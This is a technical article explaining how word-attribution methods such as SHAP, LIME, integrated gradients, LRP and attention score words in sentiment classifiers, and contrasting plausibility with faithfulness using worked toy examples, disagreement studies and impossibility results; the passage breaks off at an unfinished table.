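# Word-level attributions for sentiment classifiers and the words people call decisive

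## Attribution bars, human highlights and the two questions they raise

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts texts by the attitude they express, usually into positive and negative, and it is usually tested on film reviews. It returns a label without a reason, so researchers have built attribution methods, which give each word in the text a score for its part in the label. Software often draws the scores as bars, or as colour behind the words. Someone who sees "wonderful" in deep red under the label "positive" may conclude both that the highlighted word is the right one and that the classifier used it, but these two conclusions need different evidence.

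### From a review to a number

*Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial for the SHAP attribution library, runs an off-the-shelf classifier on reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). For one review, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.924 and "negative" a probability of 0.076. The label is the one with the higher probability.

Attribution methods often use the log-odds instead, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of "positive". Here that is ln(0.924/0.076), or 2.50. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.5, and negative values favour the negative label. The methods convert probabilities to log-odds because probabilities do not add up well. One extra unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98, because there is little room left below 1. Log-odds are the more natural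 scale when word scores must sum to the output, and SHAP's tutorial recommends them for that reason, though it also draws bars in plain probability.

The classifier works on tokens, which a preliminary step produces by splitting the text according to a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Google's language model of the same name, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. In the SHAP tutorial, "I like this movie." becomes seven tokens: four words, the full stop, and a special marker at each end. The term "sci-fi" becomes three tokens, each of which can have its own bar. Anyone comparing these bars with the words a person marked has to put the pieces back together first.

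Three kinds of classifier appear in most of the research.

Recurrent networks with attention process the tokens in order and keep a vector, a list of numbers, for each. An attention layer gives each vector a weight, with the weights summing to one, and passes the weighted average of the vectors to an output layer that produces the probability. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks of this kind that process the text in both directions. The weights look like attributions. For example, the paper prints a heat-map of the weights over a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", and a reader could easily take the weight on "waste" as the reason for the negative label.

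Developers train fine-tuned encoders, the best known of which is BERT, in two stages. During pre-training, they hide 15% of the tokens in a large body of unlabelled text and adjust the model until it predicts them well from the context on both sides. During fine-tuning, they add one output layer and train the whole model further on labelled examples, such as reviews. Every input starts with a special marker, and the output layer uses that marker's final vector. The classifier in the SHAP tutorial is a compact variant of BERT.

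Prompted large language models do not need this extra training. A person writes an instruction, and the model writes the label. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers with access to those probabilities can use the probability of a word such as "Negative" as the output to explain. Huang and Chan (2026) do this with Llama and Mistral models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

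Another way to get attributions is to ask a language model for them. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to return a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a score between −1 and 1 for each word. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education.", ChatGPT gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and zero to the rest, with full confidence in the label "positive". Such scores are a self-explanation, the words a language model names when someone asks which ones decided its answer. Drawn as bars, they can look just like other attributions, but the model generates them as text, whereas a library such as SHAP computes its scores from how the output changes when parts of the input are removed. The stated confidence is also generated text and need not equal any probability inside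 the model.

### A real set of bars

Few readers would call the review that scored 0.924 positive. Its writer loves science fiction and tried to like the programme, but complains of "cheap cardboard sets", "stilted dialogues" and "painfully one-dimensional" characters. The SHAP display starts from a base value of 0.437, the output when the whole text is masked (replaced by neutral symbols), and the bars account for the rise to 0.924. The longest bar by far is for "good", at +0.268, while "painfully one-dimensional" gets −0.028.

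This "good" comes from an aside about another series, in which the writer is sure that there are people "who think Babylon 5 is good sci-fi". No one would offer the word as a reason to watch, and that makes its bar interesting to a developer, because it suggests where the classifier went wrong. If the display had highlighted the complaints about the sets instead, it would have looked more sensible but would not have explained the error.

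People's own choices of decisive words are collected separately. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases in a positive review that would tell someone to see the film, and those in a negative review that would tell someone not to. Their sample highlights include "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie". A human rationale is the set of words a person marks as the reason for a label. It records only whether each word was marked, with no size or sign.

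### One sentence, two questions

In this invented example, a classifier gives the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is not bad" a 0.73 probability of being positive, which is a log-odds of 1.0. The table shows a possible attribution beside the words a person might mark when asked why the sentence is positive. Each square stands for 0.2 units of log-odds and is filled for "positive" or hollow for "negative".

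| Word | Invented score | Invented bar | Person's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | | |
| plot | 0 | | |
| is | 0 | | |
| thin | −1.2 | □□□□□□ | |
| but | 0 | | |
| the | 0 | | |
| acting | +0.4 | ■■ | marked |
| is | 0 | | |
| not | +1.2 | ■■■■■■ | marked |
| bad | +0.6 | ■■■ | marked |

The scores sum to 1.0, starting from zero for an empty text. The bars match the person's highlights, since the three words with positive scores are the three marked words. "Thin" has a long bar and no mark, but this is no disagreement because the person was looking for reasons in favour of the positive label. This kind of match is called plausibility. Some writers use the term more loosely. In the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a plausible explanation is one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model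 Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a version that is easier to count, in which plausibility is agreement between the explanation and a human rationale, such as "great movie" for a positive review.

We can't tell from the table whether the bars match the classifier, because the table doesn't show how the classifier arrives at 0.73. This match is called faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reports what the model's prediction depended on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that researchers still mostly define faithfulness informally or through particular tests, but the informal definition is enough to show that an explanation can have one of the two properties without the other.

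Imagine two very simple classifiers. The additive classifier holds a fixed score for every word, exactly the scores in the table, and sums them. The "but" classifier gives a log-odds of +1.0 to any text that contains "but" and −1.0 to any text that does not. A classifier could pick up such a rule from training reviews in which writers who used "but" mostly ended on praise. The rule would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without expressing sentiment. Both classifiers give the sentence a probability of 0.73. They part ways once words go missing:

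| Words removed | Additive classifier | "But" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| "not" | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| "acting", "not" and "bad" | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| "but" | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The invented bars are faithful to the additive classifier because they correctly show how it uses each word. This holds even though the classifier oddly counts "bad" as faint praise and would give "The acting is bad" the same 0.73. For the "but" classifier, the same bars are entirely wrong. Three words with positive bars have no influence, nor does "thin", which has a negative bar, and the one word that matters has no bar. The person's marks are the same in both cases, so the bars are as plausible for the "but" classifier as for the additive one, despite being unfaithful.

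It is just as easy to construct an attribution that is faithful but implausible. For the "but" classifier, this could be a single bar of +2.0 on "but", which raises the output from −1.0 to +1.0, with zero on every other word. This attribution accounts for the prediction exactly but shares no words with the person's rationale.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the same distinction with an example that doesn't require an unusual classifier. Suppose an extra component, trained on reasons written by people, writes a reason for each of a model's decisions. Its reasons will tend to sound right, but nothing in how it was built ties them to the model's decisions. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets and measures for explanations, also acknowledge that a model may supply words that people find agreeable but that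 its output did not rely on. Terminology varies across the wider literature. Jacovi and Goldberg found "persuasiveness" used for plausibility, and "fidelity" or "trustworthy" used for something close to faithfulness. They also found many papers that did not specify whether they were measuring plausibility or faithfulness.

### Who relies on the bars

Developers use attributions to inspect their own classifiers. The SHAP tutorial starts with single reviews, then averages over twenty to show which tokens generally push the output towards "positive". For researchers, sentiment is a convenient task for testing attribution methods. Huang and colleagues say that it is often the first task people try, because strong words such as "fantastic" and "terrible" intuitively match high scores. But on a sentence with one emotive word, a method that traces the classifier's behaviour and a method that simply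 highlights emotive words can give the same result.

Other uses carry higher stakes. Huang and Chan name healthcare and finance as fields where users need faithful evidence about a model's decision, and Jacovi and Goldberg mention health, commerce and law. Both papers argue from what users need, and neither counts actual users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here because it gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

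An explanation may help people and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat-map that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the model when the heat-map looked sensible and would make better decisions as a result, even though the coloured tokens had no bearing on any prediction.

### The texts

Four collections of English reviews supply most of the material. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) assembled the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. It has 11,855 sentences from film reviews, cut into 215,154 phrases, and three people rated the sentiment of each phrase. Studies that classify sentences only as positive or negative, including Jain and Wallace's, drop the neutral ones. The IMDb collection, Stanford's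 *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 whole reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all strongly positive or strongly negative. In the versions that Jain and Wallace used, the average length is 19 tokens for SST and 179 for IMDb.

The film reviews with marked rationales come from an existing collection of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. Zaidan and colleagues marked rationales in 1,800 of these and kept the other 200 for testing. The reviews are longer still, at about 774 tokens in the version that DeYoung and colleagues distribute. Most mix praise, criticism and plain description, so a mostly critical review can end in a recommendation. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built a two-way set from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. It has 560,000 reviews for training and 38,000 for testing. One and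 two stars count as negative, and higher ratings as positive.

A label on a review is enough to train a classifier, but it does not show which words a reader found decisive. The phrase ratings in SST do not show this either, since a person can rate "thin" as negative without treating it as the reason for a verdict on the whole sentence. Researchers need human-marked words, like those of Zaidan and colleagues, to measure plausibility, but they can measure faithfulness with only the classifier and a way to find which words its output depends on.

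## What it means for a word to be important to the classifier

Researchers use at least seven formulas to measure how much a classifier's output depends on a word. Even for a classifier simple enough to write out in full, these formulas can give the same word different scores, sometimes with opposite signs. Most of these differences arise because the formulas measure different quantities that are all called "importance", not because of errors. A bar in an attribution chart is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which quantity it shows.

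In the formulas below, N is the set of words in the text and M is the number of words in N. S is any subset of N, f(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S remain, and φᵢ is the score of word i. Outputs are in log-odds unless described as probabilities.

### "Not bad", worked in full

Imagine a classifier that responds to just two words, "not" and "bad":

| Text | Log-odds of "positive" |
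|---|---|
| no words | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

The classifier labels "not bad" positive, with a probability of 0.73. The table fully describes the classifier, so any trouble in scoring the two words can't come from not knowing how it works.

The simplest method is to delete one word, keep the rest and see how far the output falls. This is the leave-one-out score:

φᵢ = f(N) − f(N without i)

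Deleting "not" lowers the log-odds of the positive label from +1 to −3, so "not" scores +4. Deleting "bad" lowers them from +1 to −1, so "bad" scores +2. Both words seem to favour the positive label. The scores sum to 6, although the whole text has log-odds of only 1, because deleting either word breaks up the phrase "not bad" and each score includes the full loss from breaking it up.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied leave-one-out to three recurrent networks trained on the film-review sentences of SST. They measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, which is not always the label the network chose. A negative score means that removing the word makes the correct label more likely. In the positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", the word "bonehead" scored −0.82. Scores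 also varied widely between networks. The word "disaster", averaged over the test sentences containing it, scored 3.7 in the most accurate network and 0.02 in the least accurate.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, starts from an empty text instead. Add the words one at a time, note how much the output changes when word i arrives, and average that change over every possible order. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives the formula as

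φᵢ = (1/M!) Σᵣ [f(Bᵢʳ with i) − f(Bᵢʳ)]

where r runs over all M! orders and Bᵢʳ is the set of words that come before i in order r. Two words have only two orders:

| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "bad" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 | +2 |
| "bad", then "not" | +4 | −3 |
| Average | +1.5 | −0.5 |

The scores now sum to 1, the log-odds of the whole text, but "bad" has changed sign. Both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "bad" only when "not" is there to reverse it, while the Shapley value also counts the effect of "bad" on its own. An editor who wants to know whether cutting "bad" would make the output less positive needs the leave-one-out score of +2, because the Shapley value of −0.5 would give the wrong answer. Shapley values are the right choice for an auditor who wants to divide the whole output among the words.

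Many orders put the same words before i, so the sum can run over selections of words instead of orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, use this version:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here S runs over all selections that leave out i, and |S| is the number of words in S. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores, only this formula has three properties: the scores and the base value add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word adds at least as much as before in every context. The proof does not show that someone looking at a review needs these properties, and the editor above does not need them.

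Leave-one-out takes M + 1 runs of the classifier, but exact Shapley values need an output for each of the 2ᴹ selections. A 19-token sentence, the average for SST, has 524,288 selections, and for a 179-token IMDb review the number has 54 digits. Most selections are also fragments nobody would write. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspected that outputs on such unfamiliar combinations could distort the scores.

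A score from either formula describes the classifier, not the language of reviews. Suppose "not" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so that it has no statistical link to the label. The classifier in the table still uses it, and both formulas give it a large positive score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients can all give non-zero scores to such features. These proofs are a good reason not to read a bar as "this word indicates praise", but they don't count against reading it as "the classifier uses this word".

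### Gradients

A neural network turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The entries of the vector can take any value, so it makes sense to ask how the output would respond to a tiny change in them. The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is that rate of response, and gradient times input multiplies it by the embedding xᵢ:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, this is the word's weight times its value, which is exactly what the word adds to the output. Other models need more care. To apply the formula to the "not bad" classifier, let n and b be 1 when "not" and "bad" are present and 0 when they are absent. This expression reproduces all four outputs:

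f = −n − 3b + 5nb

The gradient for "not" is −1 + 5b, which is 4 when "bad" is present. The gradient for "bad" is −3 + 5n, which is 2 when "not" is present. Since both inputs equal 1, gradient times input gives +4 and +2, the same values as leave-one-out. The two methods match exactly because f is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so the slope equals the drop in f when that variable goes from 1 to 0.

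A gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the input, where the function may be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ (an input that stands for the absence of any signal) to the actual input:

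φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With the empty text as the baseline, n and b both equal α along the line. The average of −1 + 5α is +1.5, and the average of −3 + 5α is −0.5. These averages equal the Shapley values. Integrated gradients always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Usually, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

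Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the whole path from baseline to input. The Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

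For text there is a further difficulty. Gradient methods depend on outputs for values between 0 and 1, which correspond to no text at all, since a review can't contain 0.6 of "bad". Another classifier could use this expression:

f = −n − 3b + 5 · max(0, 4n + b − 4)

It also gives 0, −1, −3 and +1, so nobody could tell the two classifiers apart by submitting texts. The scores are nevertheless quite different:

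| Method | "not", "bad" with 5nb | "not", "bad" with 5 · max(0, 4n + b − 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +4, +2 | +4, +2 |
| Shapley value | +1.5, −0.5 | +1.5, −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | +4, +2 | +19, +2 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.5, −0.5 | +3, −2 |

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME replaces the classifier with a simpler one that imitates it near the text in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then looks for the word scores that minimise

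Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − φ₀ − Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ)², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is a copy, zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in it and 0 if not, φ₀ is a constant, and D is the distance from the original text x. The user sets σ, which controls how fast the weight falls with distance, and limits the number of words with non-zero scores to keep the explanation short. A LIME score is therefore the average effect of keeping the word in the text, in a neighbourhood that the user's settings define.

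Those settings can change the sign of a score. "Not bad" has four possible copies, including the full text and the empty one. If all four get the same weight, the best fit gives "not" +1.5 and "bad" −0.5. If the full text has weight 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the best fit gives "not" +3 and "bad" +1. As the weight on the empty text goes to zero, the scores approach +4 and +2.

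The fitted model can also imitate the classifier poorly. With equal weights, it gives "not bad" log-odds of −0.25, so it predicts the opposite label from the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is strongly non-linear near the input, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit's quality. Because the copies are random, a second run can also produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such uncertainty in fitting LIME.

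KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, performs the same kind of regression with other weights. A copy that keeps k of the M words gets the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. The weight is infinite for the empty and full texts, which forces the fit to match the classifier exactly at both. With these weights, and no limit on the number of words, the regression returns the Shapley values. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general scheme in which a method fits a simple model to the classifier over some neighbourhood of the input. Seen this way, LIME and KernelSHAP differ mainly in which incomplete texts they count most.

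For all but the shortest texts, KernelSHAP works from a sample of the possible copies. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) uses at most 512 copies, enough to cover every selection of words in a text of up to nine words. For longer texts, the result is an estimate of the Shapley values and has sampling error.

### Scores from inside the network

The formulas so far treat the network as a function from inputs to outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through its layers instead. It starts with the output and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this until it reaches the tokens. In its basic form, the relevance R of unit i is

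Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. An LRP score is thus the share of the output that arrives at a word under this rule.

The weak point is that the shares depend on the wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two small networks that always have the same output:

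- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. In the top network, the inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the final unit, so the rule splits the output of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5. In the bottom network, the subtraction of 1 happens earlier, so the contributions and the scores are both 2 and −1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

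Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect because they hold that networks with identical outputs should have identical attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. The requirement is reasonable if an attribution is meant to describe how outputs depend on inputs. But someone interested in the steps of the computation might object that the two networks take different steps, and that a method that ignores this difference leaves out relevant information. With LRP, though, it is hard to know whether a difference in scores reflects an interesting step or an arbitrary detail of construction.

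Attention weights are the easiest scores to get, because the network has already computed them. The attention layer gives each position a number sᵢ and turns these numbers into the weights for averaging the vectors hᵢ:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), with the output layer receiving Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The weight αᵢ measures how much of the vector at position i goes into the average. It is never negative, so it can't show which label a word favours. In a recurrent network, the vector at the position of "bad" also carries information about the words around it. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a token can influence the output through the network's memory as well as through attention. BERT-like models have attention in every layer, so a single score per token requires a rule for combining the layers, such as attention rollout. Researchers have long disputed whether any of these weights count as explanations.

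### What takes the place of a missing word

A program can remove a word by deleting it and closing the gap, or by replacing it with a mask symbol, a padding token (the filler that evens out text lengths), a vector of zeros, or words drawn from other texts. Each replacement slightly changes the question from what happens when the word is gone to what happens when something else is in its place.

Delaunay compares two of these choices, deleting the word and replacing it with a mask symbol. Deletion keeps the text fairly natural but shifts the positions of other words. A mask symbol keeps every other word in position, but it doesn't appear in the pre-training of models that only learned to predict the next token, so their output may change because the symbol is unfamiliar. Masked tokens did appear throughout BERT's pre-training, though.

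Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero for integrated gradients on text. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a zero vector is the extreme case of an unimportant word. They concede that no real text has such embeddings.

The baseline affects the word attributions. For the SHAP tutorial's science-fiction review, the bars had to sum to 0.487 because the score rose from 0.437 for the masked text to 0.924 for the full review. With the same classifier and review, a different filler that gave the masked text a score of 0.60 would have required the bars to sum to 0.324.

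Another choice is how to combine scores into one score per word. Gradient methods produce a score for every entry of an embedding, often hundreds per token, and software usually adds these up. Some programs take the length of the vector of scores instead, which discards the sign. Adding the token scores to get a word score is natural because it preserves the total, but the sum may differ from the score the word would get as a single unit. Suppose a tokeniser splits a word into two pieces, and the output rises from 0 to 1 only when both pieces and one other word are present. Each of the three tokens has a Shapley value of ⅓, so the split word gets ⅔. If the program treats the word as a single unit, it gets ½. The gap is wider with leave-one-out, where the pieces score 1 each and sum to 2, but removing the whole word lowers the output by only 1. For comparing scores with words that people marked,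 it is better to mask whole words from the start, as Delaunay does.

### When either word is enough

In "not bad", the effect of each word depends on the other. Reviews also contain words that could replace each other. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.50 probability of being positive with neither "wonderful" nor "superb", 0.95 with either one alone, and 0.99 with both.

Leave-one-out gives each word 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04, because the other word still supports the label. The Shapley value averages a word's effect when it is added first, 0.45, and when it is added second, 0.04, which gives each word 0.245. Deleting both words would lower the output by 0.49, but someone looking only at the leave-one-out bars might conclude that the classifier hardly depends on either.

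Part of this gap comes from measuring in probabilities, which change little near 1 even when the log-odds change a lot. In log-odds, the leave-one-out score is 1.65 and the Shapley value is 2.30. Delaunay describes the same effect for a classifier with redundant cues, where removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

However, log-odds do not always help. Delaunay tested KernelSHAP on models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, using both natural text and tasks with planted rules. When the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, log-odds made it easier to recover rules in which either of two cues was enough, but harder to recover rules that needed both. On natural text, log-odds did not consistently help.

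### How far the methods disagree on real classifiers

The toy cases show that methods can disagree, and in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured how much. They trained three copies each of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and a bidirectional recurrent network with attention. For each copy, they scored the tokens of 500 test texts with several methods and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

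The table includes three methods not yet described. DeepLIFT is related to LRP and compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate Shapley values. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

| Methods compared | DistilBERT, SST | DistilBERT, IMDb | Recurrent, SST | Recurrent, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
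| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The methods other than attention agree fairly well on the recurrent network but mostly do not on DistilBERT. A τ of 0.05 means that two methods put only 52.5% of token pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings.

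Some of this disagreement is harmless, as with "not bad", because the methods measure different quantities. But Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so a τ of 0.04 between them on the same sentences means that at least one must be far off. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree most closely, but this is weak evidence that either is accurate, because one is built on the other and they could easily share errors.

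Kendall's τ somewhat understates the agreement between attribution methods, because it counts the order of "the" and "an" as much as the order of "dull" and "brilliant". Neely and colleagues show heat-maps for the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial" in which the methods highlight roughly the same words, yet the average τ between the methods is 0.01.

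Some researchers had judged new explanation methods, particularly attention, by whether they agreed with established ones. Neely and colleagues argue against this because no method has been shown to be good enough to serve as the standard, and several rankings may be equally good. They suggest that people check explanations against their own intuition for the task. That would test whether an explanation is plausible, but it would not show which method correctly describes the classifier's behaviour.

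Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods to a recurrent network that sorts news by topic. They compared the eleven highest-scoring words, about a quarter of an average text, at the top of the ranking where users look. The simple gradient and gradient times input had 61% of these words in common. When a word also had to hold the same rank in both lists, agreement fell below 10% for most pairs of methods. This test is demanding because two random rankings of 44 words would share about 25% of their top eleven but would agree on rank only about 2% of the time. KernelSHAP, despite its theoretical appeal, agreed less with the other methods than LIME did.

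Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either chose between explanations arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

### Scores from different training runs

Retraining the classifier can also change the scores, even when the method stays the same. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, trained a French BERT-like model 100 times to tell news from opinion articles. The runs used the same 8,000 texts and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the texts. Bogaert and colleagues then used LRP to explain the predictions on ten short extracts. LRP always gives the same scores for the same network and text, so any variation in an extract's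 scores had to come from training.

All 100 networks chose the same label for eight of the ten extracts, but their token scores varied. Bogaert and colleagues measured this by correlating each network's scores with the average of the others'. The mean correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. Correlations with an average tend to be higher than correlations between individual networks, so if all pairs of networks are about equally similar, 0.5 implies a correlation of only about 0.26 between any two. Agreement was even lower on the single highest-scoring token, the one most readers would notice first.

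*Signal or noise?* reports a similar result for heart-trace classifiers, where attributions from models trained with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.52. The paper treats this as evidence against the attribution methods, arguing that equivalent models should have similar attributions. But implementation invariance applies only to networks that give the same output for every input. Two networks with the same accuracy can rely on different cues, and faithful attributions should then differ.

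*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable across runs and complete (here meaning that it orders every pair) when features overlap and equally good models use them differently. Suppose "wonderful" and "superb" nearly always occur together in the training reviews. One run may come to rely more on "wonderful" and another on "superb", with equal accuracy. Unless the ranking changes between runs, it must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two words unordered. A bar chart from one run is therefore weaker evidence about the next version of the classifier than about that run, even if both versions are equally accurate.

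### What a sum-preserving score cannot guarantee

The Shapley values for "not bad" were +1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". An additive classifier, f = 1.5n − 0.5b, has exactly the same Shapley values. Deleting "bad" raises the additive classifier's log-odds by 0.5 but lowers the original classifier's by 2. Someone who sees only the Shapley values therefore can't tell whether deleting "bad" would raise or lower the log-odds.

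Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024). It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

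The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside that interval. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with piecewise linear functions outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

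Given both conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 when the feature is at its baseline of 0 and 1 when the feature is at its current value of 1. A complete method has to give the feature a score of 1. Between those points, one model's output might rise steadily, while another's might climb to 2 halfway along and then fall back to 1. Near the current value, a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, but the feature has the same score in both.

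The consequence is a limit on any test that uses only the scores to decide between two local behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the test's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance when the second is. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A test's success rates on the two behaviours can add up to at most 100%, which random guessing already achieves. A test that recognises the second behaviour 90% of the time can therefore recognise the first at most 10% of the time. So a positive score does not guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect.

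This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the experiments used text.

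The theorem also applies only partly to text. It assumes inputs that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Embeddings vary continuously, and a position in a sentence can hold any of thousands of tokens. But a word that is either present or deleted has only two states, so the theorem doesn't cover scores based purely on deletion. Those scores have a similar problem, though, as the two classifiers with the same Shapley values show.

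Most attribution methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient correctly describes how a model responds to a sufficiently small change in the input. Anyone who can run the model can also test its behaviour directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a reasonably smooth model responds to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. Checking how the classifier's output for one review changes when the word "bad" is removed takes only one extra run.

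## What it means for a word to be decisive to a person

"Decisive" is as ambiguous for people as "important" is for classifiers. A reader who calls a word decisive may mean that it supports the label, that it is enough on its own to settle the label, or that changing it would reverse the label. Some researchers also look for decisive words by tracking where readers look longest. These four senses require different data and can pick out different words in the same sentence.

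### Four senses on one sentence

Suppose a reader judges "The plot is thin but the acting is not bad" to be positive. The table gives one reasonable answer for each sense of "decisive". The last column is a guess, based on how readers tend to look longer at rarer words.

| Words | Support "positive" | Enough alone | Changing them reverses the label | Hold the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
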